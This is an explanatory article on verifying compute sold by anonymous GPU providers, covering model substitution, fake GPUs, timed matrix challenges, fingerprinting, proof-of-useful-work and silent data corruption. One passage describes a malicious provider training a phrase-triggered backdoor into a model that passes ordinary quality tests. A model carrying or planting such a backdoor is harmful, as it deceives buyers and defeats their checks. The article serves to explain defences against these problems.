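# Verifying AI Workloads on Untrusted, Permissionless GPU Providers

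## What can go wrong when strangers rent out GPUs

In a permissionless GPU market, anyone who owns a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can sell computation. Nobody vets these sellers, called permissionless providers, and they can trade under identities created a minute earlier. Buyers often pay for inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. Some networks also pool strangers' machines to train new models.

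GPUs rented from strangers are attractive because they are cheap. Gaming PCs and office workstations sit idle for much of the day, and their owners have already paid for them. Darkbloom's *A new topology for private inference*, which describes a market for idle Macs, lists the open model GPT-OSS 20B at $0.07 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), half what it gives as the typical price elsewhere. Supply is also plentiful. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reported in September 2026 that Salad, an established platform, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, helped train a language model of 8.6 billion parameters. The paper warns that an unknown participant "may be underpowered,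 unreliable, or adversarial", and the operator cannot inspect the machine to find out which.

### One job, from request to payment

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a market for inference. Suppose a buyer wants a model to translate ten thousand customer reviews. The provider has already posted a signed quote listing its GPU type, the models it can run, its opening hours and its price. The buyer's request names a model, the settings, a deadline and a maximum price. A gateway matches the request to the quote and signs a job envelope, a record of the agreed terms that identifies the exact model weights, the software versions and the input. Buyer and provider each keep a copy, so the gateway cannot later change the terms unnoticed.

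The job then travels through a relay to the provider's machine, which may be a PC in somebody's bedroom. The machine is supposed to run the model but may do something else. Either way, it returns the translations with a signature. The provider and gateway both sign a receipt for the output and the amount due. An auditor may check the job, and a settler releases the money after a waiting period. Auditors are one kind of validator, a party that tests providers or checks their results on behalf of buyers or the network. The buyer, provider, gateway, auditor and settler are five roles, though one company can hold several of them. On BeeNet, a live network that Lin and Zhang treat as an early instance of their design, the operator runs the audits itself.

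The envelope and the receipt establish what the parties agreed to and what the provider delivered, but neither is evidence of what ran on the machine in between.

Customers of known cloud companies cannot inspect the machines either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that cloud customers cannot check whether a provider trained or ran a model as the contract required. But the contract gives them somebody to hold responsible. The company has a registered name, published terms and corporate invoices, and it stands to lose other customers if a fraud is discovered. A permissionless provider may have none of these, and if the market bans it, it can come back under a new key.

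*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time of writing. These sellers don't need to own GPUs, but their buyers are in much the same position as people who rent GPUs from strangers.

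### Lazy, malicious and faulty providers

A lazy provider tries to collect its fee without doing all the computation it was hired to do. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the common ways to do this at inference: serving a smaller or older model, storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or reducing the reasoning effort. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider can also send a stored reply to a similar question instead of running the model.

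Serving a smaller model than promised saves only small sums, but it can turn a loss into a profit. Lin and Zhang calculate from BeeNet's published prices that an owner earns $0.056 per million output tokens. A 350-watt card that produces 100 tokens a second uses $0.078 of electricity per million, so an honest owner at that speed loses money. A smaller model that runs four times as fast at the same wattage uses about $0.019, which leaves a profit. An honest owner can reach the same figure by serving many requests at once, if there is enough demand. Providers may also have little income to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* put earnings on the Darkbloom network at $1.23 a day.

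Zhang and colleagues tested directly for substitution in eight models on each of three shadow APIs. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (46%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's characteristic replies with those of the real model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These results are good reason to think that anonymous paid sellers sometimes deliver something other than what they advertise. The 46% figure doesn't estimate how often GPU owners cheat, because the team chose the three services partly for their popularity, and a fingerprint that matches another model supports substitution without proving it.

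Providers may also be tempted to cut work in training, where the bills are larger. In Jin and colleagues' example, a customer pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained with one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. A rough quality check may not catch this. In a shared training run, a lazy participant can copy someone else's contribution and submit it as new. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with open participation and used scoring rules designed partly to stop such copying.

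A malicious provider wants to change the result and may be willing to spend money to do so. At inference, it could run the correct model and then edit the reply, for example to recommend a particular supplier or insert a vulnerable software package into generated code. In training, the standard worry is a backdoor, in which extra training examples teach the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears and to act normally otherwise. Jin and colleagues note that an attacker can delete those examples from the dataset afterwards, and that ordinary quality tests will miss the behaviour as long as the trigger stays secret. Penalties that outweigh the cost of the skipped work can deter a provider who cheats to save electricity, but may not deter one with an outside reason to corrupt the result. Lin and Zhang concede that their analysis counts only saved computation as the cheat's gain.

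A faulty provider is honest but has bad equipment. Some faults stop a job outright. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 data-centre GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by GPU or memory faults. That is about one interruption per 2,100 GPU-days, so a single well-maintained GPU rarely fails this way, but a job running on all 16,384 stops about every three hours. Home machines have no maintenance crew, and they also go offline when their owners want them back.

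Silent faults are worse because failing memory can change a number in the middle of a calculation without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The result is a wrong answer for the buyer at inference, or a wrong gradient (the list of small changes to a model's weights that one training step calls for) during training. Software on each machine in the Agora run shut the machine down when it found invalid values in a gradient, but that kind of check misses wrong values that are plausible.

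An honest vendor can also appear to be cheating. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a vendor that uses the right weights but different inference software, rules for splitting text into tokens or numerical routines, so its answers drift from the reference. A buyer who sees only the answers may not be able to tell this vendor from one that swapped the model.

### What a buyer may want to know

A buyer may want an answer to any of these questions:

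- Is the GPU real, and is it the type the provider advertised? (In 2024 people registered GPUs that did not exist on io.net, a GPU marketplace.)
- Does it work reliably, with correct results and without vanishing halfway through a job?
- Did it run the buyer's program on the buyer's data?
- Who can read that data?

Verifying one property of a provider does not verify the others. A genuine, healthy, high-end GPU can run the wrong model, and a slower card than the buyer paid for can still produce a correct translation. The gatekeeper in the Agora system separately checks a new machine's memory and network speed, whether its client software is unmodified, whether other machines can reach it, and its identity, but none of these checks covers the results the machine later computes. Passing a test also does not show how a provider handles ordinary requests. *Ventor-QTest* includes a provider that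 guesses which requests are tests, sends those to the faithful model and sends the rest to a cheaper one.

Privacy differs most from the other problems because copying a prompt leaves no mark on the output. Lin and Zhang say that the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts it receives, and their design initially sends outside machines only jobs whose buyers have agreed to this. Darkbloom, by contrast, promises that its Mac providers serve requests without getting "a usable view of the prompt". Such promises usually rely on attestation, a statement signed with a chip's built-in key that identifies the hardware and software running. Even if the prompts stay secret, a machine with faulty memory can still return wrong answers.

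### Why checking costs so much

Bitcoin can rely on work done by strangers because checking the work takes far less computation than doing it. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, and a Bitcoin miner has to find an input whose hash falls below a target. Nobody knows a better method than trying one input after another. If one hash in 2^40 falls below the target, the miner needs about a trillion attempts on average, but anyone can check the winning input by hashing it once.

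The obvious way to check a model's answer is to run the model again on the same input and compare the results. This costs about as much as producing the answer did, so checking every job this way roughly doubles the buyer's bill.

In verifiable computing, the provider computes a function F on the buyer's input x and returns the result with a proof that the buyer can check with far less work than computing F(x). Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formalized the idea in 2010, and in theory it covers any function. In practice, it gives the provider much more work, since making the proof for a large model can take thousands of times as much work as running the model, according to Jin and colleagues.

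Older projects used a cruder check. SETI@home, which used volunteers' PCs to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent each piece of work to at least two machines and accepted a result once enough of them, often just two, agreed. BOINC, a related software platform, joined volunteers' computers for many scientific projects. Volunteers had little motive to cheat because the reward was credit on a scoreboard, though a participant could alter the SETI@home software to return plausible results without doing the work. Lin and Zhang overstate this slightly when they write that volunteer computing pays nothing, "so there is no motive to cheat".

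Payment gives every participant a reason to cut corners. It also undermines the old remedy of comparing answers, because two matching answers are evidence only if two separate people produced them. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. For example, one owner with two free identities can send the same wrong answer twice and collect two fees.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

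A sound hash function such as SHA-256, which Bitcoin miners use, can also serve as a fingerprint for data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A 256-bit string can therefore identify a file of model weights large enough to fill a disk.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data in advance. The provider publishes the hash first and reveals the data later, so anyone can hash the data and check that the two hashes match. If the data is easy to guess, the hash alone can reveal it, because someone who suspects that the answer is "yes" can hash "yes" and compare. Adding a random string, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. Lin and Zhang's job envelope includes a salted hash of the buyer's input, so the record fixes the prompt without exposing it.

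A commitment does not prove that an output is correct, because a provider that ran the wrong model can still commit to the wrong output. It does prevent the provider from changing its reported results later, which is useful when the provider commits before learning what will be checked. In Jin and colleagues' system, the provider commits to intermediate results while the job runs, and the customer chooses afterwards which stretch of the work to examine.

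A Merkle tree commits to many items with a single hash, called the root. To build one for four receipts, A, B, C and D, somebody hashes each receipt to get a, b, c and d. They then join a and b and hash the pair to get ab, do the same with c and d to get cd, and hash ab and cd together to get the root. To prove that C is in the tree without revealing the contents of A, B or D, somebody hands over C, d and ab. The checker hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, hashes ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root.

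Lin and Zhang want every receipt in a public log that supports proofs of inclusion, modeled on Certificate Transparency, the public record of website security certificates. If an operator dropped an awkward receipt, somebody could then notice. Each proof needs one extra hash per level of the log's hash tree, so a proof for a tree with a million receipts needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

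### Why honest machines disagree

With hashes it is cheap to test whether two results are exactly equal. Unfortunately two honest GPUs often produce results that are not.

The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so they round the result of nearly every addition. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, cannot represent any number between 256 and 258. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the small numbers first gives 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces the discrepancy but does not eliminate it.

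A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and the grouping can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests in progress. This can slightly change the result, so honest runs of the same computation can differ, which is called nondeterminism. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, trace how these differences spread from layer to layer through the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and shift the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Occasionally two tokens are nearly tied and the shift changes which one is chosen, after which the rest of the answer can be entirely different.

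Boniardi and colleagues are too sweeping in concluding that exact recomputation fails as a check even under strict control of hardware and software. Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 16 requests across two models, with settings that always take the most likely token, and each model returned identical text every time. Sixteen requests are few, all were reported as running on the same type of GPU, and identical text can come from slightly different activations. Still, comparing text looks workable on uniform hardware, which a market that admits any GPU does not have.

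Nondeterminism also limits the use of hashes, because a difference in the last digit of one activation produces a completely different hash. Jin and colleagues therefore use a hash to confirm that the stored numbers are the ones the provider committed to, then test whether a fresh calculation agrees with those numbers within a tolerance. The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept differences between honest machines, but this also lets a lazy provider skip some of the computation without being caught. *FlashProve-Next* aims to limit that saving to at most 10% of the computation for each model.

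## Testing whether the rented GPU is the one advertised

In April 2024, somebody tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to io.net, a marketplace that planned to reward suppliers with its own cryptocurrency, to collect rewards for hardware they did not have. The chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, describes the incident as a Sybil attack in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

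Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* mentions a trade in virtualized GPUs, which can make one card look like many. Some attackers used leaked user IDs to alter device records, making io.net's public explorer list machines that did not exist. The network had recently reported more than half a million nodes. After running tests, io.net put the number of verified nodes at 120,000, then found that people had inflated that number too and settled on about 12,000. That figure counts only GPUs that were active and able to work in a cluster, so some of the GPUs it leaves out may have been real but switched off.

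A provider can easily fake a GPU because the network receives the card's name as text. The marketplace's client program reads the name, such as "NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090", from the graphics driver and sends it to the network. The client and the driver both run on the provider's computer, so the provider can change what either one returns. The provider can also fake the card's memory size and its UUID, an identifier that works like a serial number. Some data-centre chips support attestation, which lets them prove their identity cryptographically, but most consumer cards don't.

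io.net now sends every device a hash puzzle like Bitcoin's each hour. It also checks that the device has the memory it reported, since quite different cards can hash at similar speeds. A script can register a million names for nothing, but it cannot produce a million GPUs' worth of hashes.

A single puzzle is a poor measure of a card's speed, though, because the time it takes to find the right hash is random. If the advertised card needs ten seconds on average, it will take more than 30 seconds on 5% of attempts, while a card five times slower will finish within ten seconds on 18%. A validator therefore has to average over many puzzles. io.net warns suppliers that a correctly configured device will occasionally fail for this reason.

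### Timed challenges

Large matrix multiplications make a better test of speed. They take nearly the same time on every run, and they are also most of what a GPU does when it runs a language model. A typical challenge goes like this:

1. The validator sends a fresh random seed of a few dozen bytes and starts a clock.
2. The GPU expands the seed into large matrices that fill most of its memory. The provider cannot prepare them in advance because the seed is new.
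3. The GPU multiplies the matrices in a chain, using each product as an input to the next multiplication.
4. The provider returns a small part of the result or a hash of it. The validator stops the clock, checks the answer and rejects it if it is wrong or late.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Each entry in the product of two such matrices takes 32,768 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10^13, operations. A GPU that sustains 400 teraflops (400 trillion operations a second) finishes in 0.18 seconds, and one that sustains 80 teraflops takes 0.88 seconds. A bad internet connection could also add a few tenths of a second, so it is safer to chain ten matrix multiplications, which take 1.8 seconds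 on the faster GPU and 8.8 seconds on the slower one.

At two bytes per number, each of these matrices is 2.1 GB. Uploading one over a 20-megabit home connection would take about 14 minutes, so the provider returns only a small part of the result.

Chutes, a network where anonymous GPU owners run models, has a test of this kind called GraVal. The seed includes information about the device, and 95% of the card's memory must be available for the multiplications. According to Chutes, the GPU performs consecutive multiplications, and the test takes only diagonal slices of the matrices to reduce data transfer. Because the multiplications are consecutive, the diagonal of the last product depends on every entry of the product before it, so a provider can shorten only the final step. If there were just one multiplication, the provider could compute the diagonal alone with 1/32,768 of the work.

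Chutes also derives an encryption key from the card's UUID and a random challenge, and claims that only the advertised GPU can decrypt the traffic it receives. That claim looks too strong because a UUID isn't secret. Another GPU with enough memory could presumably derive the same key from the same UUID and challenge. The timing may show that the GPU is fast enough, but not that it has that UUID.

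### Checking the product cheaply

The validator also has to check whether the returned numbers are right, preferably without owning an equally fast GPU. Rusins Freivalds published a shortcut in 1977. Suppose the provider returns a matrix C and claims that it equals A times B. The validator picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and computes Br, then A(Br). It then computes Cr and checks that it equals A(Br), as it must if C is correct.

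If C is wrong, even in a single entry, the two vectors differ at least half the time. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong, and pair each possible r with the one that differs from it only in position j. Changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two vectors in row i, so that difference can be zero for at most one r in each pair. With k independent choices of r, the chance of missing a wrong product is at most 1/2^k. Monfared and colleagues used five, which gives at most 1 in 32, and 20 would give about one in a million.

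A round needs three matrix-vector products, or about 6n² operations for n × n matrices, while the full multiplication needs 2n³. One round therefore takes fewer operations by a factor of about n/3. For n = 32,768, that factor is about 11,000 for one round and about 2,200 for five.

The provider has to commit to C before it learns r. Otherwise it could compute A(Br) itself, send that in place of Cr and skip the multiplication. The validator also needs all of C, so Freivalds' check saves computation but not bandwidth. Over a slow connection, the provider could instead commit to the rows of C with a Merkle tree, then reveal a few that the validator picks at random. Recomputing a row takes only 2n² operations. Checking twenty random rows will miss an isolated error, but has a 99% chance of exposing a provider who skipped a fifth of the rows.

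Freivalds' bound assumes exact arithmetic, so comparing A(Br) with Cr in floating point requires a tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, a provider can multiply at lower precision, which is about twice as fast on many recent GPUs, and appear to own a better card. Filling the matrices with 8-bit integers avoids this problem because a 32-bit running total can hold every sum exactly at this size, so all correctly working GPUs get identical results.

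### Fingerprints and locations

A timed challenge measures speed and memory, which thousands of cards share, so it can't confirm that a buyer has the same card today as yesterday. That requires a test that can tell individual cards apart.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to identify a GPU from the layout of its chip. A GPU's processor cores (strictly, streaming multiprocessors) sit at different distances from different parts of the memory. Their program, which needs only ordinary user rights, times reads from each core to a set of memory locations and records the results as a latency map. They ran an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. The typical core's timing varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average read time.

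A fingerprint also has to differ between chips, and the evidence for this is thinner. Alpay and Alpay compared the 170 cores of the RTX 5090 with the 188 cores of an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and a simple classifier assigned every core to the right card. But they compared one card each of two different models, so the result does not show that the maps can tell two RTX 5090s apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, report re-identifying GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

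The maps look more useful for identifying the type of GPU. An older V100 showed no division in its memory. The cores of an H200 fell into two groups of 66, and reads across the divide took 31 extra cycles. The cores of a B200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, fell into two groups of 74, and reads across the divide took 30 extra cycles. Alpay and Alpay again tested only one card of each type, but these patterns follow from the chip's design, so other cards of the same type should show them too.

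A provider with full control of the machine could still return invented timings. Alpay and Alpay hash the measurements into a certificate, which prevents later changes but doesn't show that they are real. They concede that the method is not tamper-proof and describe it as a check for cooperative hosts.

They also tested where the servers were. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a server that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. For the B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide set of measuring devices with published locations. They discarded one probe that reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

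The precision depends on having a probe nearby. The V100 had fewer probes close to it, and its bound was 270 km. In a separate test with 30 landmarks, the timings ruled out nine of eleven candidate cities but could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik. A host can add delay but cannot remove it, so a short round trip is good evidence that the machine accepting the connection is close by, but that machine may not be the one that contains the GPU. Alpay and Alpay address this by combining the timing with the latency map, which again depends on the host returning real measurements.

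### Testing memory on an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which the owner may have modified both the computer and the GPU. Their work is meant for AI governance, where an overseer wants to know whether a GPU is secretly being used for something else, but a buyer could also use their memory test.

The validator has the provider store 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory. Later, at a time the provider can't predict, the validator sends fresh random numbers. The GPU has to return a hash that depends on these numbers and on reads scattered through the stored data. If the provider has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for other work, the reads have to cross a much slower link. Across 550 measurements, the gap between the two cases was more than 350 milliseconds, enough to notice over the internet. When a 72-billion-parameter model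 ran on the same card, part of the test data spilled into main memory and the response slowed visibly.

Monfared and colleagues did not set a pass mark or measure how often the test would reject a correctly advertised GPU or accept a misrepresented one. The test data must be incompressible, because otherwise a card with too little memory could rebuild pieces of it when needed, as it could with matrices generated from a short seed. Incompressible data has to be sent in full, which takes 80 minutes for 60 GB at 100 megabits a second. The data also occupies most of the card's memory during the test, so the test suits an idle machine better than one running a buyer's model.

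### How providers get around the tests

Someone with a slow card can forward the challenge to a faster one. The seed is tiny, so forwarding it adds little more than the network delay. In the earlier example, the owner of the 80-teraflop card could send the seed to a 400-teraflop GPU 50 milliseconds away and have the answer in 0.23 seconds. Any time limit loose enough for honest people on home connections would probably allow that. Longer challenges don't help, because the extra delay becomes a smaller share of the total time.

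Monfared and colleagues try to tie a calculation's answer to the hardware that ran it. GPU models round slightly differently, so a fixed calculation produces a pattern of small deviations typical of the model. They scramble the stored data with a key made from this pattern, so a different model should return a wrong answer or take longer. The method cannot detect a provider who borrows another GPU of the advertised model, as the team accepts. A latency map might expose the borrowed card if the host reports it honestly. Otherwise, the best defence is probably to test so often that the provider would have to keep a GPU of that model available all the time, which would leave it little reason not to rent that GPU out.

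An owner can also sell one card under several identities. A verifier can detect this by testing the identities at the same time, because two identities cannot both fill 95% of the same card's memory, and two multiplications that share a card each take about twice as long. This does not work if the tests are staggered. io.net tells suppliers to expect up to 15 minutes of testing per hour, and if each test took the full 15 minutes in its own slot, one card could pass the tests for four identities.

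The validator doesn't know which identities share a card, so it has to test large groups together. Suppose it picks a random half of the network in each round. Two identities on one card will both be picked a quarter of the time, so after ten rounds there is a 94% chance that they have been tested together at least once. The owner can still pass by renting spare cards for the few seconds each test lasts. Separate markets don't usually coordinate their tests, so a card listed on two of them fails only if one market tests it while the other's job is running, which should slow the test down. Monfared and colleagues ran language models alongside hash puzzles on a T4, an older data-centre card, and the puzzles took longer with the larger model.

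Finally, a provider can pass the test with an H100 and then serve customers from a cheaper GPU. Only repeated tests at unpredictable times help against this. Monfared and colleagues wait a random time between zero and 120 seconds before each new test, with every length equally likely. This makes the timing slightly predictable, since the chance of another test in the ten seconds after the last one is only 8%. Exponentially distributed waits with the same one-minute average would keep the chance of a test in the next ten seconds at 15%, no matter how long ago the last one was. Monfared and colleagues considered this option and saw no practical advantage in it, but it might help against a provider who can swap machines within seconds.

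Repeated tests use up capacity that the owner could sell. A test that runs for fifteen minutes every hour takes a quarter of a GPU's time, while a 1.8-second challenge every minute takes 3%. Short challenges, however, miss cards that fail only after an hour of heat, which burn-in tests can catch. A test that fills the memory can't run while a buyer's model is loaded, so validators will mostly test idle machines. A provider can pass these tests with the advertised GPU and send the actual jobs elsewhere. Buyers can time their own jobs, but a fast answer may also come from a provider that is secretly running a smaller model.

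### Pearl and proofs of useful work

These challenges multiply random matrices, and nobody needs the results. It would be more efficient if the buyer's own job could serve as the test. Pearl, a cryptocurrency that launched on 27 April 2026 (Philpot, 2026), is the largest attempt at something similar. Its miners earn coins by multiplying matrices, which in principle could be the ones a GPU has to multiply anyway to run a model.

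*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) describes the method. (Weinstein is also Pearl's co-founder and chief executive.) The miner starts with two matrices, A and B, and adds noise to both. The noise comes from a hash of the matrices and a fresh seed, so the miner cannot choose inputs that make the noisy product easy to compute. The miner then multiplies the noisy matrices block by block, hashes the intermediate results, and earns coins if a hash falls below a target. Because the noise has a simple structure (low rank), the miner can subtract its effect and recover AB with little extra computation. The procedure takes only slightly more computation than an ordinary multiplication.

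Together AI, which sells access to AI models, announced a partnership with Pearl because of this. It wrote that GPU cycles used for training and inference could produce the coin "at no additional cost", and offered one model at over 25% off.

But miners choose A and B themselves. Komargodski and Weinstein designed the protocol so that multiplying two all-zero matrices is as hard as multiplying any others. This stops miners from saving work with trivial inputs, but trivial inputs also earn as much as useful ones.

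Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, examined how miners used this freedom. Basu looked at 8,012 workers in a mining pool with about 21% of the network's computing power and concluded that all of them had hardware that could run AI models. But the dominant mining program contained no text strings associated with AI software, and it used about 3 GB of GPU memory, too little for the weights of a large model. Basu also wrote a miner that multiplied random matrices. The pool accepted 44 of its results, three from an Nvidia card and 41 from an AMD card.

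Basu estimates that the network consumes 112 megawatts on the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 cards, and concludes that it does no useful AI computation. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The accepted results prove that random matrices earn coins, and the analysis of the program makes it likely that most miners in the pool use nothing else. But Basu did not inspect the software on individual workers, and nearly four-fifths of the network's power was outside the pool. The protocol also cannot distinguish real model weights from random matrices. The incentives still favour Basu's conclusion, because Basu estimates that running inference alongside mining would reduce a miner's mining speed by 10–30%.

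Pearl does not appear to have replied to Basu directly. Its published position is that the work is useful for economic reasons, because people who need to multiply matrices anyway can earn coins by doing so and cut their AI costs. Basu objects to treating Together AI's discounted model as an example, arguing that it runs on Together AI's own GPUs and that the coins merely subsidize its price.

Whatever the true share of useful work is, a valid Pearl proof shows only that somebody multiplied some matrices, not that they did the buyer's work. Checking whether the matrices look like they came from a model would not help much. Miners' uniformly random numbers are easy to distinguish from typical model weights, but Basu found that numbers drawn from a bell curve resemble those weights closely enough to pass a simple statistical test and take almost no extra computation to generate.

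A more promising fix, which Pearl's white paper lists as future work, is to make miners use matrices submitted by paying customers. A miner could still profit by posing as its own customer and submitting random matrices, unless the fees it lost exceeded the value of the coins.

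## Testing whether the hardware is healthy and stays available

A genuine RTX 4090 can still overheat, corrupt data or drop off the network halfway through a job, and its owner may not know anything is wrong. Nvidia's driver reports many faults by writing numeric error codes, called XID codes, to the machine's system log. Other faults show up only as slower performance or incorrect results.

### Common faults and their signs

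When a GPU gets too hot, it throttles, or lowers its clock speed, to avoid damage. Belotti and Chang (2025), in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, describe the machines their company, Modal, rents from the large cloud providers. Over several months, one provider's H100s at times ran above 90°C. Performance began to fall at temperatures in the mid-70s and was about half its peak at 94°C, so an overheated card can look to a buyer like a cheaper model.

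Data-centre GPUs store extra bits alongside their data (error-correcting code, or ECC), which let them repair a single flipped bit and detect larger errors. They can also replace a bad row of memory with a spare one. Many consumer cards lack ECC or leave it off, so a flipped bit on those cards becomes a wrong number. Even with ECC, a failing GPU may give little warning. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in which one GPU replaced 254 rows in 55 days without producing any XID codes (the Nvidia driver's error codes) before the host computer stopped recognizing it.

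A GPU's connections can also fail. A fault in NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in the same server, produces an XID code. A PCIe link, which connects a GPU to the rest of the computer, can drop to a lower speed without producing one. In the worst case, the driver loses contact with the card and reports that it has "fallen off the bus". Home machines can also go offline because the power is cut, the router fails or the owner wants to play a game.

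Silent data corruption has no visible sign at all until somebody checks the results.

### An acceptance test

A buyer can look for these faults before trusting a machine with real work, starting with the cheapest test:

1. Read the error counters, which takes a few seconds. Uncorrected memory errors, replaced memory rows, XID codes and a slow PCIe link all point to a card with a history of trouble. The provider's own driver reports these figures, so the provider can falsify them as easily as the card's name. Bad figures are a good reason to reject a machine, but clean ones are weak evidence.
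2. Run the GPU at full load for up to an hour. This burn-in catches poor cooling, weak power supplies and cards that disconnect under strain. The buyer should time the finished calculations with its own clock, because a falling rate reveals throttling even if the host reports a comfortable temperature.
3. Run the same job twice and compare every bit of the output. A few minutes will catch a card that makes frequent errors, and rare errors need much longer. The software must use fixed random seeds and deterministic settings. A defect that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass, so the buyer should also compare the output with a stored answer from a healthy card of the same model (different models can honestly disagree).
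4. Measure bandwidth within the GPU's memory, between the GPU and the computer, between GPUs, and to the internet. Short tests take a minute or two in total and catch degraded links and poor connections.
5. Repeat the tests during the rental to catch machines that deteriorate. An hour of testing a week costs 0.6% of the rental time, but the buyer's job has to stop while a test has the GPU.

The buyer needs reference figures for the exact variant of the card. Belotti and Chang measured 678 teraflops on one version of the H100 and 405 on another, so a healthy card of the second kind could look throttled if judged by the first card's figure. They also report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool takes at least a minute at its shallowest level and around an hour at its deepest. Modal runs only light checks when it starts a new machine, because the cloud companies already test their hardware, and saves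 the deeper checks for machines it keeps for a week or more. A buyer renting a stranger's PC has less reason to skip the hour-long diagnostic, because no cloud company has tested the hardware.

Routine tasks also make useful bandwidth tests. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) timed the download of a 22.1 GB software package on many GPU clouds. The best took less than ten seconds, and many of the low-rated ones took more than four minutes.

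Someone renting many machines for one job should test them together. Lablup's cluster showed no major problem in tests on two to four servers. When 60 servers loaded the training data, they overwhelmed the shared storage, and loading took more than eight hours. After the engineers fixed this, loading took less than eight minutes.

### How silent data corruption gets through

Comparing outputs bit by bit is the only one of these tests meant to detect silent data corruption, and a defective machine can still pass it. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced identical results down to the last bit, and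 any difference within a pair came from the defective machine.

Error rates varied widely between machines. In one part of the model, the worst machine got 2.9% of the values wrong. Another made about one error per 10^14 values, and three made none in this experiment. The errors also came in bursts. In a separate training run, one machine worked perfectly for 450 steps before its model began to drift from the model trained on a healthy machine.

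The load on a machine also affected how often it made mistakes. Comparing results after every part of the model slowed the machines down, and one machine rarely made mistakes at that pace, but it made them at every training step when the team compared results only once per step. A machine can therefore pass a short or light test and still fail on the real job.

Most of the errors did little damage. They changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size, and the training loss (the usual measure of a model's error) looked the same as on the healthy machines, even as the weights diverged from those on the healthy machines. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on question-answering tasks, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on one defective machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test,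 and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's.

Ma and colleagues report that hidden defects usually cause errors only under certain conditions or after long, hard use. Some of their 15 machines passed the cloud company's tests and began to fail them only after some training work. A sample of the buyer's own job is therefore probably a better test than random matrices, and worth repeating during a long rental.

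Ma and colleagues also tried adding checksums to the matrix multiplications, which would take much less computation than repeating them, but the checksums did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest adding a spare machine to a training run to repeat the work of one other machine at each step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes repeating only the steps that produce suspicious updates. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the faults were simulated and may be easier to detect than real ones.

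### How often machines fail

The best-known failure log, published in 2024, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, while CPUs caused 0.5%. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption.

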